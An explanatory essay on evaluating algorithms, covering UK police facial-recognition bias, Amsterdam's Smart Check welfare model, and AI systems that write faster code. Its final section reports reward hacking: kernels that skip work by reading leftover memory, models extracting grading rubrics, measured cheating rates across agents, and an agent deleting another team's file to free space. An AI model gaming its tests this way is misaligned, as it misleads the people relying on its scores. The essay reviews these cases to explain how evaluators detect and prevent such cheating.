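Police have a reasonable case for accepting some false matches. A search result is intelligence, not evidence, and two people should examine it before anyone acts. Reducing the number of results can also slow identification. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifying someone took around fourteen days without face searches and typically minutes with them. Police used CCTV images to arrest Craig Walters within 48 hours of his attack on a woman he had followed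 off a bus, and he received a life sentence in 2021. Police also use the searches to identify missing and dead people.

Critics object to the idea that the system is useful only if people accept its bias. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". He added that wrong matches waste police time.

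The extent of the harm from the false matches is unclear. According to documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database by November 2025. But being questioned as a suspect can also do harm, and nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a wrong match. POST reports that the technology was implicated in the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026.

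The police case depends heavily on the human checks, which NPL did not test. These checks matter most when the software returns a false match, but they may also be least reliable then. A false match is the closest face the software could find among millions, so it will often look a lot like the suspect to a person too.

The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, examined these checks at the Home Office's request and reported in November 2026. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, summarises the findings. Police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. Officers sometimes relied too heavily on a possible match without doing enough other checks. Forces did not always record their searches, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why. They had also kept custody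 photographs that they should have deleted, which exposed the people in them to false matches.

These findings weaken the argument that trained staff will catch the software's mistakes. They don't show how often the checks fail, and the missing records make that harder to work out. If forces recorded each possible match and whether it was correct, they could also measure how changing the threshold affects real investigations.

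### Whose faces police search for

The algorithm is only one reason some groups get more false matches. A wrong match usually belongs to the same group as the person in the search picture. If police search with more pictures of young Black men, more young Black men in the database will come up as possible suspects, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone.

NPL estimated how much this matters by changing the mix of search pictures while keeping the algorithm and a threshold of 0.70 the same. It looked only at searches for people who weren't in the database. With equal numbers of pictures from each group, Black women made up 37% of the top wrong matches and White men 4%. When NPL weighted the pictures to match the people police arrest, the shares changed to 9% and 29%, and the chance that a search returned anyone fell from 34% to 13%. NPL concluded that whose faces police search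 for can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias does.

The algorithm's bias still matters. In the arrest figures NPL used, Black women were about 1% of the people arrested, but 9% of the top wrong matches. Part of that difference comes from the test database, which held as many photographs of Black women as of White men. The two sources of bias can also reinforce each other. POST quotes Amnesty International's 2023 argument that using biased technology where racial discrimination already occurs will make that discrimination worse.

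The national database has 19 million photographs, about 100 times as many as the 180,000 in NPL's, so it contains many more strangers who might resemble a suspect. If every comparison had the same independent chance of producing a false match, a false positive rate of 2.7% with NPL's database would rise to 1 − (1 − 0.027)¹⁰⁶, or about 94%, with the national one. That assumption is too simple, because some faces produce far more false matches than others and the real database has a different mix of people. But at the same threshold, false positives could be considerably more common in real searches than in the test.

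### Newer algorithms

Cognitec replied that NPL had tested an old product, version 5.5 of its software, which came out in 2020. By the time of the report, the company was selling version 5.9, and it told Biometric Update that its upgrades had improved accuracy and significantly reduced bias. NIST's tests give this some support. For West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors, Cognitec's false match rate fell from 1.9% with a 2018 version of its algorithm to 0.5% with one submitted in 2024.

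This is a fair defence of Cognitec's current software, but it doesn't help the police, who were still using version 5.5. NPL tested that version because it was the one in the national database.

The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory tested it on the same volunteers' photographs and reported the results in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). Every correct match scored at least 3,981 on Idemia's scale and no wrong match scored above 3,051, so any threshold between those scores gave no errors for any group.

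Outside that range, differences between groups reappeared. At a threshold of 2,010, the false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for White women, although NPL did not find the differences by ethnicity and gender statistically significant. At a threshold of 7,727, the software found 90.2% of Black women and 95.3% of Black men, a statistically significant difference.

The Idemia algorithm is clearly better on these images, but the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) goes too far in calling it "without bias". NPL found no bias at suitable thresholds, but it tested mostly good pictures and a database about a hundredth the size of the real one. If correct matches from poor CCTV images score below 3,052, forces will again have a reason to ask for a lower threshold. The Home Office had planned to test the algorithm in operation in early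 2026 and now expects forces to be able to start using it in 2027.

### Plans for a new law

The UK has no Act of Parliament specifically for police face recognition, so forces rely on common law, broader legislation and codes of practice. In June 2026, digital rights groups wrote to the Home Office listing the human rights protections they considered the minimum for a new law, as Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reported.

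The government set out its plans on 4 November 2026. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes specific powers and duties for police and other public bodies that use face recognition, and a new independent body to oversee them. The plans would require independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. In extreme cases, the new body could seek a court injunction to stop a force that broke the rules from using the technology.

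A requirement to test the software would not be enough without rules about its settings. Even the old Cognitec software produced no false positives for any group in NPL's test at a threshold of 0.90, so a force could cite that result while running searches at a much lower threshold. The new body would need to know which threshold each force uses and how the software performs at that threshold on the pictures police have.

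The government has yet to explain how much of this the law will cover. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) but listed several gaps. He asked who would decide whether a particular use works and is acceptable, and whether the new body would have enough resources. He expects the details in the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet put before Parliament by 17 November, the date of his statement.

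## A welfare check that met its fairness target and failed its pilot

Amsterdam did much of what critics had asked of the British police. It built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. Before the model affected anyone, the city chose a measure of fairness, tested for bias and corrected what it found, and the corrected model met the fairness target. But when the city tried it on live applications in 2023, investigations mostly went up instead of down, and the bias seemed to have switched direction.

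Outsiders rarely see this much of such a system. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that researchers have studied public-sector algorithms extensively but have done comparatively few independent evaluations of systems in use. In Amsterdam, an investigative newsroom wrote its own tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and sent back totals, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes.

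### What the city wanted

A national algorithm for spotting fraud in Dutch childcare benefits contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how Amsterdam tried to build a fairer welfare algorithm.

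When someone in the city applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city and former fraud investigator. Smart Check would take over the first screening, but staff would still investigate and make the final decision.

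Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* lists four aims from the city's internal documents: to investigate fewer applicants, reject a higher share of those investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than the city's caseworkers. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city cared less about catching fraudsters than about keeping people out of debt, because recipients must repay any benefits they weren't entitled to. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

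The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. The model used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality and age. It was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that makes it fairly easy to see how each input affects the score. Applications that scored above 0.56 counted as investigation-worthy.

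### Four measures of the same model

To check for bias, the city had to define equal treatment in numbers. Lighthouse Reports published four measures of the original model for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Working backwards from those percentages gives the results for 1,000 applicants in each group.

| Outcome | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 209 | 354 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
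| Missed | 261 | 243 |
| Rightly left alone | 393 | 226 |

Each measure divides some of these numbers by others. "Blameless" here means that an application did not warrant investigation.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Who is worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | All flagged ÷ all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
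| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ all blameless applicants | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |

Dutch and non-Dutch applicants could both fairly complain about the model. Its flags on Dutch people were more often wrong, but it flagged non-Dutch people far more often, and a blameless non-Dutch applicant was about 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as a blameless Dutch one.

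The measures reflect different ideas of fairness. Flagging an equal share of each group, often called statistical parity, reflects the view that no group should face more scrutiny than another, whatever investigators find. An equal false discovery rate means that a flag is equally reliable for every group. An equal false positive rate means that honest applicants face the same risk of being flagged in every group.

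Amsterdam chose the false positive share, which spreads wrongful investigations evenly across each group as a whole. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022), the city's guide to choosing a measure, recommends looking at false positives when a model's decisions can hurt the people it selects. It also mentions a practical advantage: the false positive share can be calculated without knowing how many unflagged applicants were really at fault, which a city that investigates only flagged people usually doesn't know. The false discovery rate has the same advantage, but Amsterdam rejected that measure because it focused narrowly on the model's efficiency.

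### COMPAS and the conflict between measures

Researchers worked out why such measures conflict after a dispute over COMPAS, a score that estimates a criminal defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have received a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. ProPublica was comparing false positive rates, while Northpointe was in effect comparing false discovery rates.

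Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that both sides had described the score correctly. She also showed that the conflict was unavoidable. Let *p* be a group's base rate, PPV the share of flags that are right (one minus the false discovery rate), FPR the false positive rate and FNR the share of real cases that the score misses. Then:

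FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting. The score rightly flags a share *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each person it rightly flags, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people. Multiplying the two gives the wrongly flagged share of the whole group, and dividing that by 1 − *p*, the share who are blameless, gives the false positive rate.

In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended within two years, so *p*/(1 − *p*) was 1.04 and 0.64 respectively. If flags were equally reliable for both groups and the score caught the same share of reoffenders in each, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times the rate for White defendants, wherever the threshold was set.

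In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores that don't use a threshold. Their three conditions are that scores are calibrated within each group, that people who turn out positive have the same average score *x* in both groups, and that people who turn out negative have the same average score *y* in both groups. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate *p*, so *p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, which rearranges to *y*/(1 − *x*) = *p*/(1 − *p*). Since *x* and *y* are the same for both groups, the base rates must be equal too, unless prediction is perfect (*x* = 1 and *y* = 0). Kleinberg and colleagues point out that this also applies to risk scores that people assign.

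Amsterdam's four measures are linked in a similar way:

false positive share = share flagged × false discovery rate = (1 − *p*) × FPR

The first equality means that a model with the same share flagged and the same false discovery rate in both groups also has the same false positive share in both. But its false positive rates then can't match unless the base rates do. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the proportion of blameless applicants, about 53% for the Dutch group and 40% for the non-Dutch group, so the base rates were about 47% and 60%. If the city had brought the false positive share to 15% in both groups with those base rates, the model would still have flagged 28% of blameless Dutch applicants and 37% of blameless non-Dutch ones.

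Better predictions can reduce all four gaps between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants at once. A perfect model would flag 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applicants and make no mistakes. The gap in the share flagged would shrink from 18 percentage points to 13, and the other three gaps would disappear. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the problem when it compares it to whack-a-mole and argues that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. The trade-off is hardest to avoid when developers can't improve the predictions and can only redistribute the errors.

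The difference in base rates may not be real either. It comes from investigators' judgements of people whom somebody had already chosen to investigate. If caseworkers had referred non-Dutch applicants only on stronger evidence, those investigations would have found problems more often even if mistakes were equally common in both groups. Consistent with this, the city found in its own analysis that caseworkers were less likely to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants. Investigators might also have been quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants.

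Fazelpour (2024) argues in *Disciplining deliberation* that a mathematical trade-off between two measures implies a trade-off between values only if the measures capture those values. He was writing about accuracy and fairness, but the same caution applies to two measures of fairness. In Amsterdam, the measures conflicted partly because problems were so common in the data. If the base rates were 6% and 8%, as they might be among ordinary applicants, 94% and 92% of the two groups would be blameless. Equal false positive shares would then mean almost equal false positive rates, though false discovery rates could still differ noticeably.

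### How reweighting closed the gap

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's chosen measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

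The city had also measured its caseworkers' errors, which governments rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. Suppose there are 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants in the data, and investigators found problems with 40 of the Western applicants and 60 of the non-Western ones. The developers could use these weights:

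| Past case | Number | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, problem found | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, no problem | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, problem found | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, no problem | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

With the weights applied, half of each group counts as having a problem, so a model gains less from treating an input as a warning sign just because it is more common among non-Western applicants. The model never needs nationality as an input, because only the developers use it, when they set the weights.

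The method worked on the test data, where Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. The city stated in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the government's Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and was better than staff at identifying which applications to investigate. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told reporters that the team could continue "because it was fair".

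But the correction worsened other disparities that the city's chosen measure didn't capture. The gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. This is unsurprising, because flags on non-Dutch applicants were already more reliable, and flagging fewer of them would tend to leave the stronger cases. The model had also been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and reweighting widened that gap. The city hadn't noticed because its bias analysis didn't include whether applicants had children.

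Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned about this kind of problem, writing that a model could treat migrants fairly overall and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. The police face search had shown a similar pattern for Black women.

### What happened in the pilot

Nearly 1,600 real applications went through Smart Check during the 2023 pilot. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased, while the applications the model flagged were about as likely to deserve investigation as those flagged by caseworkers. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Both differences were the reverse of those in the original tests.

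The city's version is more favourable. Goelzer (2024) reports in *Slimme Check*, an article on the city's research platform Openresearch.amsterdam, that in the final evaluation the model seemed to perform better than the old method and to produce fewer false positives. According to the evaluation, the bias analysis was inconclusive.

Lighthouse Reports' account of performance is more convincing than Goelzer's because it uses counts for each group supplied by the city, while Goelzer gives no figures. But neither account shows whether the model performed better than the caseworkers. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced their screening during the pilot, so the city couldn't compare the two directly.

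The pilot's result on bias may be better described as inconclusive. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. If the rate for women was 22% higher, the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. Even if it were equally likely to wrongly flag either sex, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 15% of the time. The real numbers may have been different, but a pilot of this size could easily miss a moderate bias or suggest one that wasn't there.

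### Why the tests were a poor guide

The most likely reason for the extra investigations is that the training data differed so much from the weekly applications. Investigators had found problems in more than half of the training cases, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they screened. A model learns how common problems are from its training data, so its scores will be too high if problems are much rarer in practice.

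If half the training cases were positive and the scores were reliable, an application at the 0.56 threshold would have odds of 56 to 44 of deserving investigation. If only 7% of real applications deserved it, those odds would have to be multiplied by 7/93. The chance would then be about 9%, and the city would be investigating applicants at the threshold who were very probably blameless.

This can't be the full explanation, however. With a base rate of 7% and the original model's error rates for Dutch applicants, only about 11% of flags would be correct, and the pilot's hit rate didn't fall that far. Ordinary applicants may have been easier to clear, because every blameless person in the training data had looked suspicious enough for somebody to investigate, and most welfare applicants don't look that suspicious. More than 7% of applications may also have deserved investigation, since caseworkers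 presumably missed some.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed the excess flags by raising the threshold. This would have reduced the number of investigations and probably made each flag more reliable. But the pilot didn't show whether the model would then have found more problem applications than caseworkers who investigated the same number of people.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Reweighting corrected for the difference between groups in the old investigations. If that difference was smaller among ordinary applicants, or came from how caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, the same correction would have been too strong and could have shifted errors onto Dutch applicants. That wouldn't obviously explain the change for women, because the city had reweighted only by nationality. Chance might account for some of it, and so might the labels, because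 a flag counts as "wrong" when an investigator dismisses it, and investigators may differ in what they dismiss.

When the city reran parts of its analysis for Lighthouse Reports, it couldn't reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its new results for the reweighted model differed somewhat from its published ones. Lighthouse Reports found the results substantively the same, but the discrepancies make it harder to trace the cause of the reversal.

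### What welfare recipients objected to

The people Smart Check would screen had opposed it before the pilot began. The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, heard about the plans in late 2021 and advised the city to stop in March 2022. Openresearch.amsterdam lists three objections. The council considered it discriminatory to treat characteristics such as age as signs of fraud. It thought processing so much personal data was disproportionate because it estimated that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to the city using algorithms on its citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

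The city removed age and some other inputs but carried on. This addressed part of the objection about discrimination but left the other two largely unanswered. An equal false positive share means that groups bear the burden of wrongful investigations equally. The council was asking whether the city should impose that burden for so small a problem, and even perfect fairness on all four measures wouldn't have settled that.

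De Koning doubted that any version would have won the council's approval, because its members were afraid of another scandal. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said they had wanted to know whether the system would benefit them. She and other advocates thought the city should deal with benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, and with the distrust that recipients felt from officials. De Zwart suggested using the technology instead to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.

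### What officials and experts concluded

De Koning and others on the team wanted about another year to test and improve the model. De Zwart advised the city to end the project because it risked automating unequal treatment and hadn't shown enough benefit to justify that risk. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the city couldn't be sure of preventing discrimination. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

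Bodaar later said that the city may have been unwise to begin with such a complicated system, and that it would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party member of the city council, worried that all the procedures had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified and what counts as bias. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, argued that such systems work only when people accept them. Some researchers want the people most affected to have more say in defining fairness, and de Zwart and others think cities shouldn't build these systems at all.

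The strongest objection to the city's decision to stop the pilot was that caseworkers are biased too. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why governments hold algorithms to a higher standard than caseworkers, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that by stopping the pilot, the city was choosing to return to a process with its own biases.

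They have a point, because the city's analysis had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often, much as the model did in the pilot. But the pilot gave the city little reason to switch, since the model led to more investigations without a clearly better hit rate. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.

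## AI-written programs scored by how fast they run

Amsterdam had to rely on investigators' opinions to score its welfare model. Speed seems much easier to measure, because a computer can time thousands of programs without human help. Companies now use AI systems to rewrite programs to make them faster. Some of the resulting speedups have been real and valuable, but others came from programs that skipped the work they were supposed to do.

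### Proposing, timing and keeping the fastest

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a typical system. Language models propose changes to a program, and an automatic evaluator runs each new version, checks its output and scores the version. The system stores the versions and gives the models some of the most promising ones as starting points for the next round.

The score is often a speedup, which is the original program's running time divided by the new version's. But running times are noisy. Pirazzini and Lange (2026), in *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares Using Language Models*, mention as causes other programs competing for the processor, the machine's temperature, and whether the data are already in its fastest memory. This noise matters more when a system picks the best of many versions. Suppose it tries 200 versions that are all exactly as fast as the original,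 and noise shifts each measured time by about 5%. The luckiest version will typically seem to take about 14% less time than the original. If the evaluator averages 25 timings of each version, that false gain shrinks to about 3%.

Pirazzini and Lange took the median of several timings for each program. They also reran the original program each time, so that a busy machine would slow both programs.

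A speed score also needs a way to deal with wrong answers. KernelBench, a benchmark for AI-written GPU code, combines the two in one number. A GPU, or graphics processor, is the kind of chip on which developers train most AI models, and a kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on it, such as multiplying two matrices. KernelBench compares each kernel with a baseline from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and calculates:

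fast_p = (programs that are correct and more than *p* times as fast as the baseline) ÷ (all programs)

The table shows five invented results.

| Program | Output | Speedup | Counts towards fast₁ | Counts towards fast₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | 0.8× | No | No |
| B | Correct | 1.1× | Yes | No |
| C | Correct | 1.3× | Yes | No |
| D | Correct | 2.5× | Yes | Yes |
| E | Wrong | 40× | No | No |

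Here fast₁ is 60% and fast₂ is 20%. Program E doesn't count toward either score because its output is wrong. If the evaluator mistakenly accepts that output, fast₁ rises to 80% and fast₂ to 40%. The average speedup among accepted programs is distorted far more, rising from 1.4 to 9.1. KernelBench's score therefore limits how much a single false speedup can add, but it still depends on the evaluator rejecting wrong outputs.

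### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced a system called the AI CUDA Engineer. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. Sakana said its system could turn PyTorch code into kernels that ran 10 to 100 times faster, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, an article on the technology site Hackster.

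Outside users who tried the code found otherwise. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* reports that one measured a threefold slowdown. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that Sakana's original code was wrong in a subtle way. Some of the kernels were reusing memory that still held earlier results, which let them skip the calculation.

An ordinary-looking test can produce this kind of fault. The evaluator first runs the baseline to get the right answer, then frees the memory that holds it. When the new program allocates memory for its own output, it receives the same block, with the right answer still in it. If the program then does nothing, the evaluator finds a correct answer and records a tiny running time, which may be accurate even though the program did no work.

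A search for speed is especially likely to turn up such a program, since doing nothing is faster than any real calculation. If the language model produces even one version that benefits from the flaw by chance, the search will keep that version. An evaluator can guard against this flaw by overwriting the memory before each run, or by running the new program before calculating the right answer.

Sakana admitted the problem and said it had found its system could also exploit other weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks. It said it had since made its evaluator robust against many of these loopholes. It apologised to readers and promised to revise its paper and results.

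### How often AI systems game their tests

Researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking. The name comes from reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts. NIST explains that developers have to design training tasks carefully, or models will learn unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

In 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported high rates of reward hacking on RE-Bench, its set of research engineering tasks. Some models, especially OpenAI's o3, often got their scores by exploiting the test environment. One task asked for a faster version of a script that trains a model further, without changing the resulting model. A program could cheat on a task like this by copying a finished model instead of training one. METR found reward hacking in almost 100% of attempts at that task, according to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench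 reward hacking results*, an independent replication.

High rates of reward hacking continued into 2026. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites METR's finding that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode test. The model used elaborate methods to extract the grading rubric from the testing software.

The newest models vary widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent is a model that can carry out a task over many steps, for instance by running commands and editing files. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives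 rates for other models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

The small differences near the top of that ranking mean little, because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the best and worst models is much too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself.

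Few of these scenarios are likely to resemble a search for faster code, but some share its structure. In one, a user asked an agent to free up space in a shared store of program files, and the agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. This freed up space, which is all a simple score would have measured.

Even Gray Swan's lowest rate could be a problem for an automated search. Suppose each of 200 proposed programs had an independent 0.8% chance of containing a cheat. The chance of at least one cheat would be 1 − 0.992²⁰⁰, or about 80%. If the evaluator missed it, the program containing it would probably have the best time and become a model for later programs.

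Experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) suggest that cheating can spread from one agent to another. The experiments used six leading models and about 20,000 agents, which could see a record of their teammates' work. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. A search system that reuses its best programs would therefore do well to delete a cheat from its records as well as giving it a low score.

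Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for agents that work through a computer's command line. Leading models could game the evaluators of 323 tasks, or 16%, given only the task description. The team also built a system that repeatedly attacks an evaluator and repairs the weaknesses it finds, so that developers don't have to patch each task by hand.

All these rates depend on what the researchers count as cheating and how much of it they detect. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of a task or does something the rules prohibit. AISI uses another AI model to look for cheating in records of the model's reasoning and actions, and treats its rates as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some cases.

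### Speedups that held up

AlphaEvolve works much like Sakana's system. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve sped up an important matrix multiplication kernel in Gemini, Google's main AI model, by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

The two figures are consistent if the kernel originally took up about 5% of the training time. A program that runs 23% faster finishes in 1/1.23, or about 81%, of the time, and saving 19% of 5% gives roughly 1%. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5%. The same arithmetic should have raised doubts about reports that Sakana's kernels could speed up model training a hundredfold, because the kernels they replaced would have to take up at least 99% of the training time.

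The 1% is the more trustworthy of Google's two numbers because it measures the job Google wanted done. A kernel that returned old results would probably have spoiled the training, and Google would have noticed if training had kept its chips busy for as long as before. Another of AlphaEvolve's programs schedules work in Google's data centres. By May 2025 it had been running for over a year, and it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide.

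More recent searches have produced larger gains on narrower problems. Pirazzini and Lange looked for faster ways to solve least-squares problems, which involve fitting a linear formula to data by minimising the squared errors. Their programs were twice as fast as well-optimised existing ones on large problems built from particle physics data. In *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms*, Aït Aoudia, Hoydis and colleagues (2026) report an algorithm for cleaning up a distorted radio signal that outperformed the best known methods and ran 3.6 times faster than the strongest of them.

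The largest gain came from Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*. Their system searched for better solvers for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle solved by finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions. On new puzzles with 2,560 variables, the best solver from the main search took a median of about 655,000 steps. The existing solver, which the team had also tuned, had solved fewer than half of them after 25 million steps, so the improvement was more than 38-fold. This figure is based on steps instead of seconds, so it would overstate the speedup if each of the new solver's steps took longer.

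### What made the scores trustworthy

Part of the explanation is how the evaluators treated wrong answers. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, which advises AlphaEvolve users, warns about scores that subtract a penalty for breaking a rule. If the score is the speedup minus 10 for a wrong answer, the incorrect program E in the table above gets 30 and the correct program D gets 2.5, so the search would keep E.

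Under Pirazzini and Lange's score, a program that misses the accuracy target on any training problem always scores below one that meets it on all of them, regardless of their speeds. If a program is accurate enough on all *K* training problems, its score is essentially the average of log₂(old time ÷ new time), so halving the time on every problem earns one point. This score can't fall below a fixed negative number, τ. A program that misses the target on any problem gets τ minus a penalty. The penalty grows with the number of problems missed, so the search can still learn from a program that almost works.

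Aït Aoudia and colleagues also let their agents run the evaluator but not edit it. This stops an agent from rewriting its own score, but it wouldn't have fixed the Sakana fault, because a program can benefit from answers left in memory without changing the evaluator.

Testing on new problems is another common safeguard. Pirazzini and Lange ran each search on 20 artificial problems and measured the result on 10 others. Google Cloud advises users to check winning programs on data that the search never used. This catches a program that has memorised the test answers or works well only on the problems used in the search. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* studies reward hacking in a similar way, comparing agents' results on tasks they could test against with their results on tasks kept back.

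New problems help less if the evaluator itself is at fault. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems that were easy to game, for example by writing the expected answers into the code. Hidden tests helped very little in detecting cheating, while an AI judge that examined the attempts was highly effective in clear-cut cases. A kernel that picks up leftover answers would also pass hidden tests if the same evaluator ran them. Other people exposed Sakana's kernels by running them with their own code.

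The test problems also have to be hard enough. Zhang and colleagues point out that a 3-SAT solver that looks fast on problems with 100 variables may be very slow on problems with over 1,000. When they scored solvers only by how many 320-variable problems they solved, the search made no progress on larger ones, probably because the starting solver could already handle 320 variables.

Zhang and colleagues' main remedy was to have AI models write 42 different scoring rules and to give more weight to rules that agreed with the others. The evidence for this is mixed. In a comparison of scoring methods, the search with combined rules produced a solver that handled puzzles with up to 1,280 variables. The search with a single expert-written rule produced a solver that handled up to 2,560 variables in one run and 640 in another. Combining rules may make a search less dependent on one bad rule, but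 similar rules can share the same mistake, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

### Real speedups that give something up

A sound evaluator rules out false speedups, but a program that really is faster may have gained its speed by dropping something the user wanted.

Numerical precision is a common example. Standard least-squares programs are slow because they are designed to give accurate answers even on very difficult data. Pirazzini and Lange got much of their speed by requiring only the accuracy a particular job needs, and their gains were largest where the accuracy target was lowest. In one of their tasks, a solution passed if its overall error was at most 0.01% above the smallest possible.

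That trade-off makes sense for someone who wants predictions, but it may be a bad one for a scientist who wants to know how much each input matters. If two inputs are nearly identical, such as a person's height with and without shoes, very different formulas can fit the data almost equally well. A program could therefore meet the error target and still give the scientist misleading weights for the two inputs. To avoid this, the scientist would have to choose a different measure of accuracy, which the method allows.

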